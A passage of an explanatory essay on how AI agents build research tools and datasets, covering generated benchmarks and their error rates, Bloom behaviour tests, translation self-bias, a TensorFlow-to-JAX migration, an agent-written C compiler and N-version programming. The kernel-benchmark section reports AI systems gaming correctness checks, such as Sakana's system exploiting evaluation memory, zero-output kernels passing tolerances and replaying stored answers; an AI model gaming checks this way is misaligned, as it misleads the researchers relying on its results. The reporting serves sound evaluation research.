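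*SETA* (2026) describes two automatic checks on generated tasks. Every test must fail if the agent does nothing and pass on the reference solution. Neither check can detect a test that rejects a different but equally good solution. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a search for this fault in SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks from real software projects. For each suspicious test, an agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the task description, then ran the tests on it. In 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%, the tests rejected a reasonable alternative. AI models decided what counted as reasonable, and in 128 of these cases the Claude and GPT models disagreed, so the exact share is uncertain. Agents also tried to repair the faults, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed a second audit. SWE-Gym's tasks come from human projects, so faulty tests are not limited to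 generated data.

### A test of AI behaviour, from description to score

Judged datasets need another method, because no simple rule can settle whether a reply is sycophantic. Researchers have had language models write tests of behaviour since at least 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues published a collection of them. Bloom, a free tool from the AI company Anthropic, automates the process from description to score. As Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bloom*, a researcher describes a behaviour and may add example conversations. One of their own descriptions was of "delusional sycophancy", in which an AI encourages a user's fantastical beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. Bloom then goes through four stages:

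1. An agent reads the description and writes a fuller account of how the behaviour appears and why it matters.
2. An agent invents scenarios that might bring it out, such as a user who believes in telepathic contact with a pet. Each scenario specifies the situation, the user and the tested model's instructions.
3. An agent plays the user in a conversation with the tested model, which lasts five turns for this behaviour. In other tests it also simulates the software tools that the model uses.
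4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

Gupta and colleagues made tests for four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models, with three batches of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

To check the judge's scores, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared the results. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the conversations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so few conversations, the usual margin of error around 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. The figure is probably also slightly high, because they had refined the judge's instructions after seeing these models' mistakes.

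Another check tested the scenarios as well as the judge. The researchers gave Claude models ten sets of hidden instructions to behave oddly, such as by flattering users or treating objects as if they had moral worth. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

The results depend on which models run the test. When GPT-5 played the user, a model instructed to grow ever more cheerful scored only about one point above the ordinary model, compared with about six points when other models played the user. In a test of whether models favour their own work, three of the four tested models changed rank depending on how much reasoning the evaluating model did. Two laboratories could therefore give Bloom the same description and get different answers, unless they also use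 the same models and settings.

*Fig*, by Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), is a newer system that tests for behaviours such as betrayal and covert coordination in games with several players. It can adapt an existing game or invent one. The agent turned 73.8% of the accepted designs based on existing games into working tests, but only 25.7% of those for invented games, because they gave it no code to start from. Adaptations made up 177 of the 204 finished scenarios, so even a system for making tests to order relied mostly on existing games.

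### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test can be misleading even if its judge agrees with people about every conversation, because the conversations may be about the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity.

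A test of political bias shows how this can go wrong. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) extended Bloom so that its scenarios could be set in any of 12 countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 out of 10 for political bias when no country was specified, which would indicate strong bias, but only 2.72 across the 12 countries. The scenarios without a country reflected Western disputes, such as that between American conservatives and progressives, while those set elsewhere brought in religion and colonial history. Someone who read only the first score would have mistaken a result about Western politics for one about politics in general.

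Part of the drop may come from the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which could have missed bias in settings it handled less well. To test candidate judges, Ayad and colleagues asked five people in each country to label 31 short examples, and Gemini 3 Flash matched the majority in 67.7% of cases. But the majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one of 11 questions about what should count as a given behaviour. Annotators in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria, for example, were stricter about stereotypes than those elsewhere. An agent can apply any of these standards, but somebody has to decide which one the test should use.

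### Errors in generated data

Published error rates range from zero to more than half, mostly depending on how much people checked the data. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of Icelandic and includes the worst case, a test that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from Wikipedia articles and nobody verified. Three specialists reviewed a sample of 250 questions and found fewer than half valid. One question was about the parents of a man the article never mentioned. A set that GPT-4o wrote and people then corrected was much better. Both models are old and Icelandic is a small language, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a current agent would do in English.

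Generated coding and research tasks are better, but they still need checking. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that people found wrong reference solutions in 12.7% of 150 generated programming tasks. *QUEST* (2026) reports filtering 17,000 generated research tasks down to 5,934. Four graduate students then read 50 of the scoring programs and found that six applied the marking criteria incorrectly.

The method with the best results writes the solution before the question. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had one model read a textbook chapter, build a chain of reasoning steps from its concepts, and then write a question based on that chain. A second model checked each step, which is easier than solving the question from scratch. Experts found wrong answers in 3% of a random sample of machine-learning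 questions and in none of the sampled finance questions. Other researchers have found higher error rates in some well-known benchmarks written by people. However, the method needs a textbook, which seldom exists for an off-path idea.

Errors that have nothing to do with the models being tested do limited harm. Suppose a share *e* of the answer key is wrong and no model happens to give those wrong answers. A model that is really right in a share *a* of cases then scores

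a × (1 − e)

With an error rate e of 12.7%, two models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% score about 70% and 61%. This narrows the gap, but the better model still leads. Errors that favour one model are worse, because they can reverse the ranking.

### Tests that favour their author

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of favouritism in translation. Three models each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little written material, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text scored its translations. The table gives each translator's average rank, where lower is better.

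| Translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude Opus 4's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank that the others give it. For Claude Opus 4 this is

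1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.55

and the negative sign means that it ranks itself better than the others do. The figures for Gemini and GPT-4.1 are −0.26 and −0.29.

Only part of this bias came from the scoring. When a separate program scored the translations, the figures were still −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude, so the texts seem to have suited the model that wrote them. Each model's texts were more like one another than like the other models' texts, even when the topics differed, and they had a narrower vocabulary than texts written by people. Selecting more varied texts reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

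Self-bias is usually smaller than it is in rare languages, because models write common languages with more variety. But Xu and colleagues also found it in ordinary chat tasks, and *Silencer* (2025) reports it in other generated benchmarks and attributes it to several causes. An automated researcher that invents a method and then writes the test for it could introduce a similar bias by choosing cases that the method happens to handle well, though neither study examined that situation.

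### What filters and spot checks can do

Researchers can reduce many of these faults with little effort. In *X-Coder*, 94% of the wrong test answers came from tests that expected an empty output, a pattern that a simple filter now removes. Statistical methods can also flag the questions most likely to be faulty for people to check. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that up to 84% of the questions flagged by one such method had evident flaws.

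Filters can remove unusual items along with bad ones. A statistical test by He and colleagues discarded puzzles that the model always failed, though some of those may have been hard rather than faulty. *SETA* instead used an agent to audit the tasks that every attempt had failed. The agent found design flaws in only about 2% of them. If it was right, discarding them all would have removed many good tasks.

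A person can check a random sample to estimate how many errors remain. If the true error rate is e, the chance that *k* sampled items are all correct is (1 − e)^k. This falls below 5% when e is about 3/k, so 100 items without an error are good evidence that the error rate is below 3%. Islam and colleagues' experts needed about 24 minutes for each question. At that rate, checking 100 items would take 40 hours, whether the dataset has 1,000 items or a million. Checking a sample doesn't establish whether the test has construct validity, though, because somebody also has to think about what the items leave out.

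The best argument for generated data is that it can fit a question for which no dataset exists. Gupta and colleagues list only one public test of whether models favour themselves, and its 110 prompts are all about comparing AI companies and their products. A researcher studying whether models favour their own work as judges would have had to borrow that test or spend a long time writing another. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to make a test for this question, and it ranked four Claude models in the same order as Anthropic's own earlier evaluation. They had given Bloom examples modelled on that evaluation, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. Even so, a rough test that fits the question may be more useful than a polished one that doesn't, and Koch and colleagues' figures on borrowed datasets suggest that researchers have often settled for a poor fit.

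### Measurements of the world

Measured data can't be made to order as software can, because logic can't filter out the errors in a made-up measurement. An agent can write a questionnaire, build the website that presents it and analyse the replies, but the replies have to come from people. Some companies sell simulated people as a substitute. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the person and this "digital twin". Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the average correlation between their answers was only 0.20. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748, the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

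Simulating more people doesn't solve the problem. If *b* is the model's systematic error and *σ* is how much its simulated answers vary, the average of *n* simulated answers has a typical error of about

√(b² + σ²/n)

The second term shrinks as n grows, but b stays. In Peng and colleagues' data, the twins' averages missed the human averages by 0.352 standard deviations, which the researchers compare to the error in a survey of about ten people. Simulated answers also vary too little. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) reports that simulated answers about trust in health care clustered around the middle of the scale more than real ones did. Better models may narrow these gaps, but checking whether they have requires new answers from people.

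Predictions can sometimes replace measurements, as AlphaFold2's did for many biologists. But its developers could train it only because laboratories had already determined many protein structures. An off-path idea usually has no such archive, and there is usually none for human performance either. Epoch AI only estimated how long an engineer would need to rebuild gotree, and measuring it would mean paying engineers to do the work.

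The argument from cheap code holds best for rule-checked datasets, where producing another item costs almost nothing and the main risk is a faulty checker. It holds partly for judged datasets. An agent can write and score a thousand conversations for little money, but people still have to define the behaviour and compare the judge's verdicts with their own, which may take days or weeks. For measured datasets, the n·c term of the cost formula remains, however cheaply an agent can write the software around them. Cheap code may therefore let researchers test ideas about reasoning puzzles without relying on inherited data long before it does the same for ideas about how people behave or how proteins bind.

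## What is lost when every researcher has a different tool?

If agents wrote a separate library for every research group, each group's experiments would run, but other groups would have trouble using the outputs. A trained model, for example, is a file of millions or billions of numbers, which is useless without code that puts each number in the right place in the network. Two groups that both use PyTorch already have most of that code. They can also share extensions easily, since a kernel that one person writes for PyTorch can work for every other user.

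Shared tools also make research easier to read. Someone who knows PyTorch can often follow a new experiment from the few hundred lines that are specific to it. If the experiment runs on a private library, the reader may have to study that as well, and the core of VibeTensor alone has 64,000 lines. An agent could summarise them quickly, but its summary might leave out the line that explains the result. Shared tools make scores easier to compare, too, and they save work. Zhou and colleagues found that managed shared services spared Athanor's agents from repeating the same tasks.

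### Why other users matter

A network effect is a benefit that grows with the number of users. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several sources of it. A telephone becomes more useful as more people get one. A popular computer attracts more software, which benefits everyone who buys that computer. The owner of an unusual car may struggle to find a mechanic to repair it. Users of a popular research library benefit in all these ways, since they can exchange trained models, choose from many extensions and find people who have already solved the same problem.

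The number of people who own the same brand matters only if brands are incompatible. Katz and Shapiro point out that the owner of a stereo record player doesn't need other people to buy the same make, because all makes play the same records. Likewise, a researcher with a custom tool loses the benefits of a shared tool only to the extent that its files and extensions don't work with other researchers' tools.

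The inequality that described the choice between tools A and B can include this. Each other user of a tool added *r* to its value. Now suppose a converter lets a researcher keep a share *k* of that value from users of the other tool. The researcher picks A, the less suitable one, when

a + r(n_A + k·n_B) > b + r(n_B + k·n_A)

which means that A's lead in users must exceed

(b − a) / (r(1 − k))

If tool B is better than tool A by 10 researcher-days, and each user adds 0.1 researcher-days to a tool's value (both numbers are invented), a researcher will still choose A once it has more than 100 users over B. With a converter that preserves 90% of the value of the other tool's users, A needs a lead of more than 1,000. With a perfect converter, the researcher chooses B however many users A has.

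If a rival tool had a lead of 100,000 users, the converter would have to preserve more than 99.9% of the value. That probably exaggerates the difficulty, because the formula gives the last user as much weight as the first. Katz and Shapiro more plausibly assume that each additional user adds less value than the one before.

### Counting converters

If *n* groups each have their own format and all want to exchange work, they need up to

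n(n − 1)

one-way converters, one for each direction between each pair. With a common format they need only 2n, since each group converts to it and from it. For three groups the number is six either way. For ten it is 90 against 20, and for 100 it is 9,900 against 200. Upkeep differs just as much. When one of 100 groups changes its format, it can break 198 direct converters, but only two if everyone uses a common format.

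A converter is a gateway technology, a device or convention that joins otherwise incompatible systems. David and Bunn studied the rotary converter in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (1991), the French version of an article from the 1980s. The rotary converter joined direct-current and alternating-current electrical networks. It worked in both directions, so it might have allowed the two systems to coexist. Instead, it helped alternating current expand and drive out direct current.

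*Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry* (Berg, 1988) discusses a case closer to software. North America and Britain had different formats for showing text and graphics on television screens, but manufacturers were already selling chips that translated between them. Berg concluded that an industry doesn't need to agree on a single standard if translators are cheap, though he noted that they can weaken the incentive to standardise.

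Agents could write converters very cheaply, each one when somebody needs it, and nobody would have to maintain them afterwards. The number of converters needed would then be far smaller than n(n − 1), because most pairs of groups never exchange anything. If each of 100 groups borrows from five others, 500 converters are enough.

Agents could also remove an obstacle to compatibility. In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society as a whole. But the most widely used research libraries are open source, so a newcomer's agent can read their code and write a converter without asking anyone.

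### Google's move from TensorFlow to JAX

Google is moving thousands of its models from TensorFlow to JAX, a newer library that suits its own chips better, and has tested AI agents for the conversion. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) estimates that converting the models by hand would take hundreds of years of expert work. Conversion involves much more than renaming commands, because TensorFlow's layers keep and update information such as running averages in the background, while a JAX program has to pass it in and out explicitly.

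Their system works in four stages:

1. An ordinary program traces all the files that a model depends on.
2. A planning agent divides the conversion into steps of at most a few hundred new lines, starting with the parts that don't depend on anything still in TensorFlow.
3. A second agent groups related steps and hands over one group at a time.
4. A coding agent writes the JAX code, compiles it, runs tests and fixes what fails. When it reports that it has finished, the system tells it to check its work for anything it missed.

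The agents ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with written guidance, part of which Gemini had derived from two models that people had already converted.

Nikolov and colleagues tried the system on six other models from YouTube, more than ten times each. All the resulting code compiled. To see how complete it was, they wrote a checklist for each model, with items such as whether it processed its inputs correctly and used the right kind of loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). Another Gemini agent checked the JAX code against the list without seeing the original. The table compares the full system with a single coding agent that had no special guidance for this task.

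| Model | Single agent | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 66% | 95% |
| Small 2 | 59% | 82% |
| Medium 1 | 43% | 90% |
| Medium 2 | 38% | 75% |
| Large 1 | 9% | 65% |
| Large 2 | 22% | 59% |
| **Average** | **40%** | **78%** |

The single agent usually reproduced the network's structure but often left out loss functions, performance measures and rules for weighting the data. Even the full system missed about 40% of the items on the large models.

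People therefore had to review and repair the code. Nikolov and colleagues measured how long this took for two models already in use. An expert needed about 16 hours to convert the first by hand and about 2 hours to bring the agents' version to the same quality, which is 8 times faster. For the second, the time fell from about 32 hours to 5, which is 6.4 times faster. Nikolov and colleagues don't say whether the guidance was based on these two models, which would have given the agents an advantage. On small open-source models, experts estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 times, because reading the generated code took up much of the time saved.

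These gains are large, but well short of the twentyfold cut in conversion costs in the optimistic version of the invented example. The project also shows that cheap conversion doesn't necessarily preserve variety, because Google is using it to move everyone to one system, as happened with the rotary converter.

### What a conversion can miss

A checklist measures how complete a conversion is, and Nikolov and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score doesn't guarantee correct code. Differential testing is stricter: it runs both versions with the same weights and compares the outputs. The team used it for an earlier set of 32 open-source models but gave it up as the main measure for real ones, because moving weights and other stored information between the libraries could be as hard as the conversion itself, and small numerical differences didn't always mean an error. The coding agents still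 wrote and ran such tests where they could.

Some differences are easy to overlook because they come from settings that nobody wrote down. Batch normalisation, a common step in neural networks, rescales each number *x* using the mean *μ* and variance *σ²* of a batch of data:

y = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. By default, TensorFlow sets it to 0.001, and Flax, the JAX library in Google's project, sets it to 0.00001. The difference changes the result by only 0.05% when the variance is 1, but it makes the converted model's numbers 41% larger when the variance is 0.001. No error message appears in either case.

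Google's guidance covers differing defaults of this kind, but other differences can go unnoticed. Nikolov and colleagues show a short example of a model before and after conversion. The original adds a penalty for large weights in one layer, which makes the model less likely to fit noise. The JAX version applies the penalty to every trainable number in the network, at half the strength. The example only illustrates the two styles of code, so it is little evidence of the quality of Google's real conversions. But the new version would compile, and it would pass a checklist that only required the model to have such a penalty.

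A model can train badly in a new library even if every line of the conversion follows the documentation. Engineers may have spent years adjusting the model around undocumented quirks of its old library, so that it now relies on them. Nikolov and colleagues call this "infra-overfitting". Many of Google's converted models were not yet in use when the paper appeared, and the paper doesn't account for subtle errors that may emerge later.

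This kind of discrepancy can be useful for research, because a finding that disappears when another group converts the experiment may have depended on a quirk of the first tool. But somebody then has to work out whether the problem is in the finding or the converter.

### More software without more use

Even a perfect converter brings no network effects if nobody else wants the tool. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much of the extra code AI produces becomes software people use. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI coding tools with developers who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. They chose the earlier period because some developers in a same-year comparison group might have been using AI unnoticed.

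The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between commits and releases to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Better models could narrow the gap.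 Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI isn't yet good at.

However, releases and downloads are poor measures of research tools. A program that one scientist uses for an afternoon may do everything the project needs without ever being released. The study also leaves out software that organisations keep private, and it couldn't establish whether the new apps were worse than older ones or just harder to find. It still gives a reason to doubt that a larger supply of bespoke research tools would lead researchers to use one another's tools more, but it doesn't show that bespoke tools are useless.

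### Common formats, different code

Researchers will most likely compromise by keeping common file formats and interfaces but varying the code behind them. *Standards in transitions* (Egyedi and Spirco, 2011) describes how this happened in freight. In the 1960s, an international committee began to standardise the dimensions of shipping containers, which made it easier to move the same box between ships, trains and lorries. Each kind of transport kept its own vehicles and ways of working. By 1990, only 1.6% of the world's fleet of dry cargo containers deviated from the standard height and length.

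Egyedi and Spirco distinguish a dedicated gateway, which joins particular systems, from a generic one, which is open to any system that follows the standard. A converter that an agent writes between two laboratories' tools is dedicated, while a common format for trained models is generic. They argue that a standard leaves the most room for change when it is simple and specifies what something must do but not how to build it.

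AI software shows signs of the same compromise. Agents wrote the VibeTensor library from scratch, but it supports common exchange formats. AMD's programming interface closely follows NVIDIA's, although the chips differ. In MirrorCode, agents rewrote gotree in several programming languages, and the new versions' outputs almost exactly matched the original's, so a biologist could in principle switch between them without converting files. These projects show that the compromise is technically feasible, but they all copied existing designs, so they don't show that researchers with unconventional tools will adopt it.

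A common format also has limits, because it can hold only what its designers anticipated. Adding an option for every unusual idea may not help. Egyedi and Spirco warn that optional features often make systems less compatible, partly because some users don't implement them and others interpret them differently. Even an official standard can split into dialects. Berg notes that variants of the programming language COBOL remained after the American standards institute approved a standard for it in 1968.

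Common formats therefore save much more conversion work for some off-path ideas than for others. A researcher who trains an ordinary network in an unusual way can write a private training program and still share the finished network as a standard file. Someone who invents a new kind of network, as the developers of capsules did, may also have to share the code that runs it and persuade other people to use it.

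## How can anyone trust a tool that only one researcher has used?

Two tools that share a file format can exchange results even if both have calculated them wrongly. Silent faults, where a program runs to the end and produces a plausible but wrong number, are more dangerous than crashes because they are harder to notice. Earlier users of a popular library have usually found most of its silent faults, but the only user of a bespoke tool has to find them alone. This work makes up much of the validation cost (*T*) in the formula for the off-path cost.

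Nobody can check a program's output without some idea of what it should be. Software engineers call a source of known-correct answers a test oracle, which may be a set of worked examples, a mathematical result, or an older program that people trust. Many programs don't have one, and this is known as the test-oracle problem. Research software is especially likely to lack an oracle, because people usually write it to find out something they don't know.

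When a trusted program already does the same job, a developer can use differential testing, which runs both programs on millions of random inputs and compares their outputs. The developer can then investigate the inputs on which they disagree, though a disagreement doesn't prove that the new program is wrong.

### A C compiler written by Claude agents

One of the most ambitious demonstrations of AI-built software depended heavily on an oracle. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can carry out. The agents worked for two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, without internet access. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of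 just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of Rust, so each line cost about 20 cents.

The compiler can build a working copy of Linux for three processor families, as well as several large databases, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but not one that could compile a large real project.

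Carlini gave a few agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation, but otherwise the agents chose their own work. An agent would pick a task and write a file marking it as taken. When it finished, it merged its changes with the others' and began again with no memory of the last session. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. He found that the checker had to be "nearly perfect", or the agents would solve the wrong problem. He collected existing test suites, and when new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks on every change.

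This worked while there were many separate failures, because each agent could take a different one. But the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is one enormous job. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established free C compiler:

1. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, and the rest with Claude's compiler.
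2. If the resulting kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its share of the files correctly.
3. If the kernel failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down where the fault was.
4. Different agents could therefore find and fix different bugs at the same time.

If one file in 1,000 is at fault, halving the set of suspect files each time finds it in about ten attempts. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding these took a further search. The 16 agents had been doing little more than one agent could until they had GCC to compare with, so GCC was useful for much more than a final inspection.

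An x86 computer needs some 16-bit code to start Linux. The compiler's version takes up over 60 kilobytes, but Linux allows only 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still faulty when Carlini published his account. The code the compiler produces is less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It can't compile every project, and Carlini's attempts to fix the remaining problems often broke something else. He also worried that people too easily assume the job is done when they see tests pass.

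*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises Chris Lattner's review of the code. Lattner, who created several widely used compilers and programming languages, was generally impressed. He thinks AI is automating the implementation of software, including rewrites and translations, and that design therefore matters more.

### Tools with nothing to compare them with

Rewrites and translations usually come with a reference to check the new code against. MirrorCode's agents could run the original program, VibeTensor's could compare their answers with PyTorch's, and Carlini's had GCC. A complete reference exists only where somebody has already built a tool for the job, so AI tool-building works best in cases where the lottery has done little harm. An off-path idea usually needs a tool that nobody has built, which leaves the researcher without a complete reference for checking it.

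Tools that are only faster versions of slow ones are an important exception. Researchers could already run capsule networks by combining standard operations, which was inefficient but gave the right answers. An agent that writes a fast capsule kernel can check it against the slow version on any number of inputs. Most new tools also have some ordinary parts, such as the code that reads files, and an agent can compare these with existing software.

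A new kind of measurement is much harder to check. Suppose an agent writes a program to measure how closely a model's explanation of an answer matches the way it reached that answer, and the program gives a score of 0.31. Even if everyone accepts the definition behind the score, nobody can look up whether a correct program would have given 0.31 or 0.6. In the invented off-path example, agents might cut the 15 days of validation to less than one if they had a reference to check against, but most of that time would remain without one.

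### What other users find

Inherited tools get much of their validation from being used. If each independent use has a chance *p* of exposing a silent bug, the chance that *n* uses expose it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In a hypothetical case where one use has a 2% chance of revealing a bug (p = 2%), 200 uses have a 98% chance of revealing it at least once. The table compares this bug with a more obvious one.

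| Independent uses | Subtle bug (p = 2%) | More obvious bug (p = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 10 | 18% | 89% |
| 50 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 98% | over 99.9% |

A researcher who lends a bespoke tool to nine colleagues will therefore probably learn about the obvious bug but not the subtle one.

But the uses have to be independent. An agent could run its own tool 200 times in an afternoon, but if it used similar data for the same purpose each time, those runs might justify little more trust than a single use. Other people bring data the tool's author never thought of, and they may know of an earlier result the tool ought to reproduce.

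Relying on other users to find bugs also has a drawback. If each use has a 2% chance of exposing a bug, it takes 50 uses on average to find it, and the 49 earlier results may all be wrong. A bug in a bespoke tool spoils only one project. Separate tools can also make a finding more convincing, because two groups that reach the same result with different code are less likely to have been misled by the same bug. How much less likely depends on how often separately written programs contain the same faults.

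### Errors that look like discoveries

Silent faults do more damage when researchers pick the best of many results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent writes 1,000 versions of a program, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a fault that makes it seem 50 times faster than the original. The fastest version without the fault is twice as fast as the original. The chance that at least one version has the fault is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, and whenever that happens, a faulty version looks fastest, producing a false discovery.

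Something similar happened to Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing GPU kernels, and claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outside analysts failed to confirm these figures. Sakana AI then admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check and so, as Import AI (2025) explained, in effect grade its own work.

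Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel can seem correct without calculating anything. The reference program leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. If the kernel's output is then assigned to the same memory and the kernel does nothing, the checking code reads the old answer and accepts it. PyTorch was a good oracle for these kernels, but the code comparing the answers was faulty, so that code needs validation too.

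Sakana AI's researchers later tested their methods more strictly. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speed-up of 3.13 times on KernelBench, the usual test for AI-written kernels. This fell to 1.49 times when the researchers excluded tasks with loopholes, some of which had allowed false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. They also cite METR's finding that about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks had problems. On their own benchmark, which tries each kernel on more varied inputs, the best kernels still ran up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch's, a real improvement but far smaller than the company had first claimed.

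New loopholes have kept appearing. KernelBench accepts a kernel's output *ŷ* in place of the correct value *y* if

|y − ŷ| ≤ ε + ε|ŷ|

where *ε* is 0.0001 for ordinary numbers and 0.01 for two less precise formats. If a kernel returns only zeros, the condition becomes |y| ≤ ε, so it passes whenever all the correct values are small enough. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found two kernels that passed in this way, although nothing in the experiment had trained the model to raise its score. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports rejecting 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for exploiting weaknesses in the test. The most common trick was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. Another was to store the right answers during the correctness check and replay them during the speed test.

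Better checks catch most of this. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests and a fairer comparison with PyTorch, then had two AI judges inspect the 453 kernels that still came out faster. Both judges flagged six, and the published table lists four of these as cheating. One judge also flagged eight kernels whose algebra was wrong but whose answers happened to fall within the permitted error. Errors like these better indicate the risk in an ordinary bespoke tool, because they can occur without the agent exploiting the test.

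This progress took well over a year and several research groups, even though the kernels had a trusted reference. The only user of a new tool would have to foresee such faults without help from other groups.

### Whether several agents can check one another

Since code is now cheap to produce, a researcher could ask several agents to write the same tool separately and trust the answers that all the versions give. Engineers proposed this method, called N-version programming, in 1978. Some argued that comparing the outputs of two versions would test both, so nobody would have to work out the right answers by hand. The method relies on the versions failing independently. If two independent versions are each wrong on one input in 1,000, both are wrong on only one in a million.

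In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system from the same description. For each set of radar readings, the program had to give 241 yes-or-no results, the last being whether to launch an interceptor. Every program passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

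If program *i* fails with probability *pᵢ* and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two programs fail on the same input is

1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ) − Σᵢ pᵢ Πⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − pⱼ)

The second term is the chance that none fails, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the formula predicts about 127 joint failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson found 1,255. The individual programs were very reliable, and six never failed, but about half the faults affected more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers.

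In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used five agent systems and 23 models to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, 27 of those 48 made no mistakes, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

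Using a different programming language didn't prevent shared faults. In 81 of the 146 pairs of imperfect programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, so two programs with this fault can agree on a wrong answer. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13.

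Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took the majority result from each possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 in a million. The worst group failed only 419 times, but that was also the number of joint failures within each of the three languages. This suggests that voting removed most of the faults peculiar to one program and left the most common shared one. They could count these failures because they had a trusted reference. A researcher with a new tool would have no such reference and would see only that the programs agreed.

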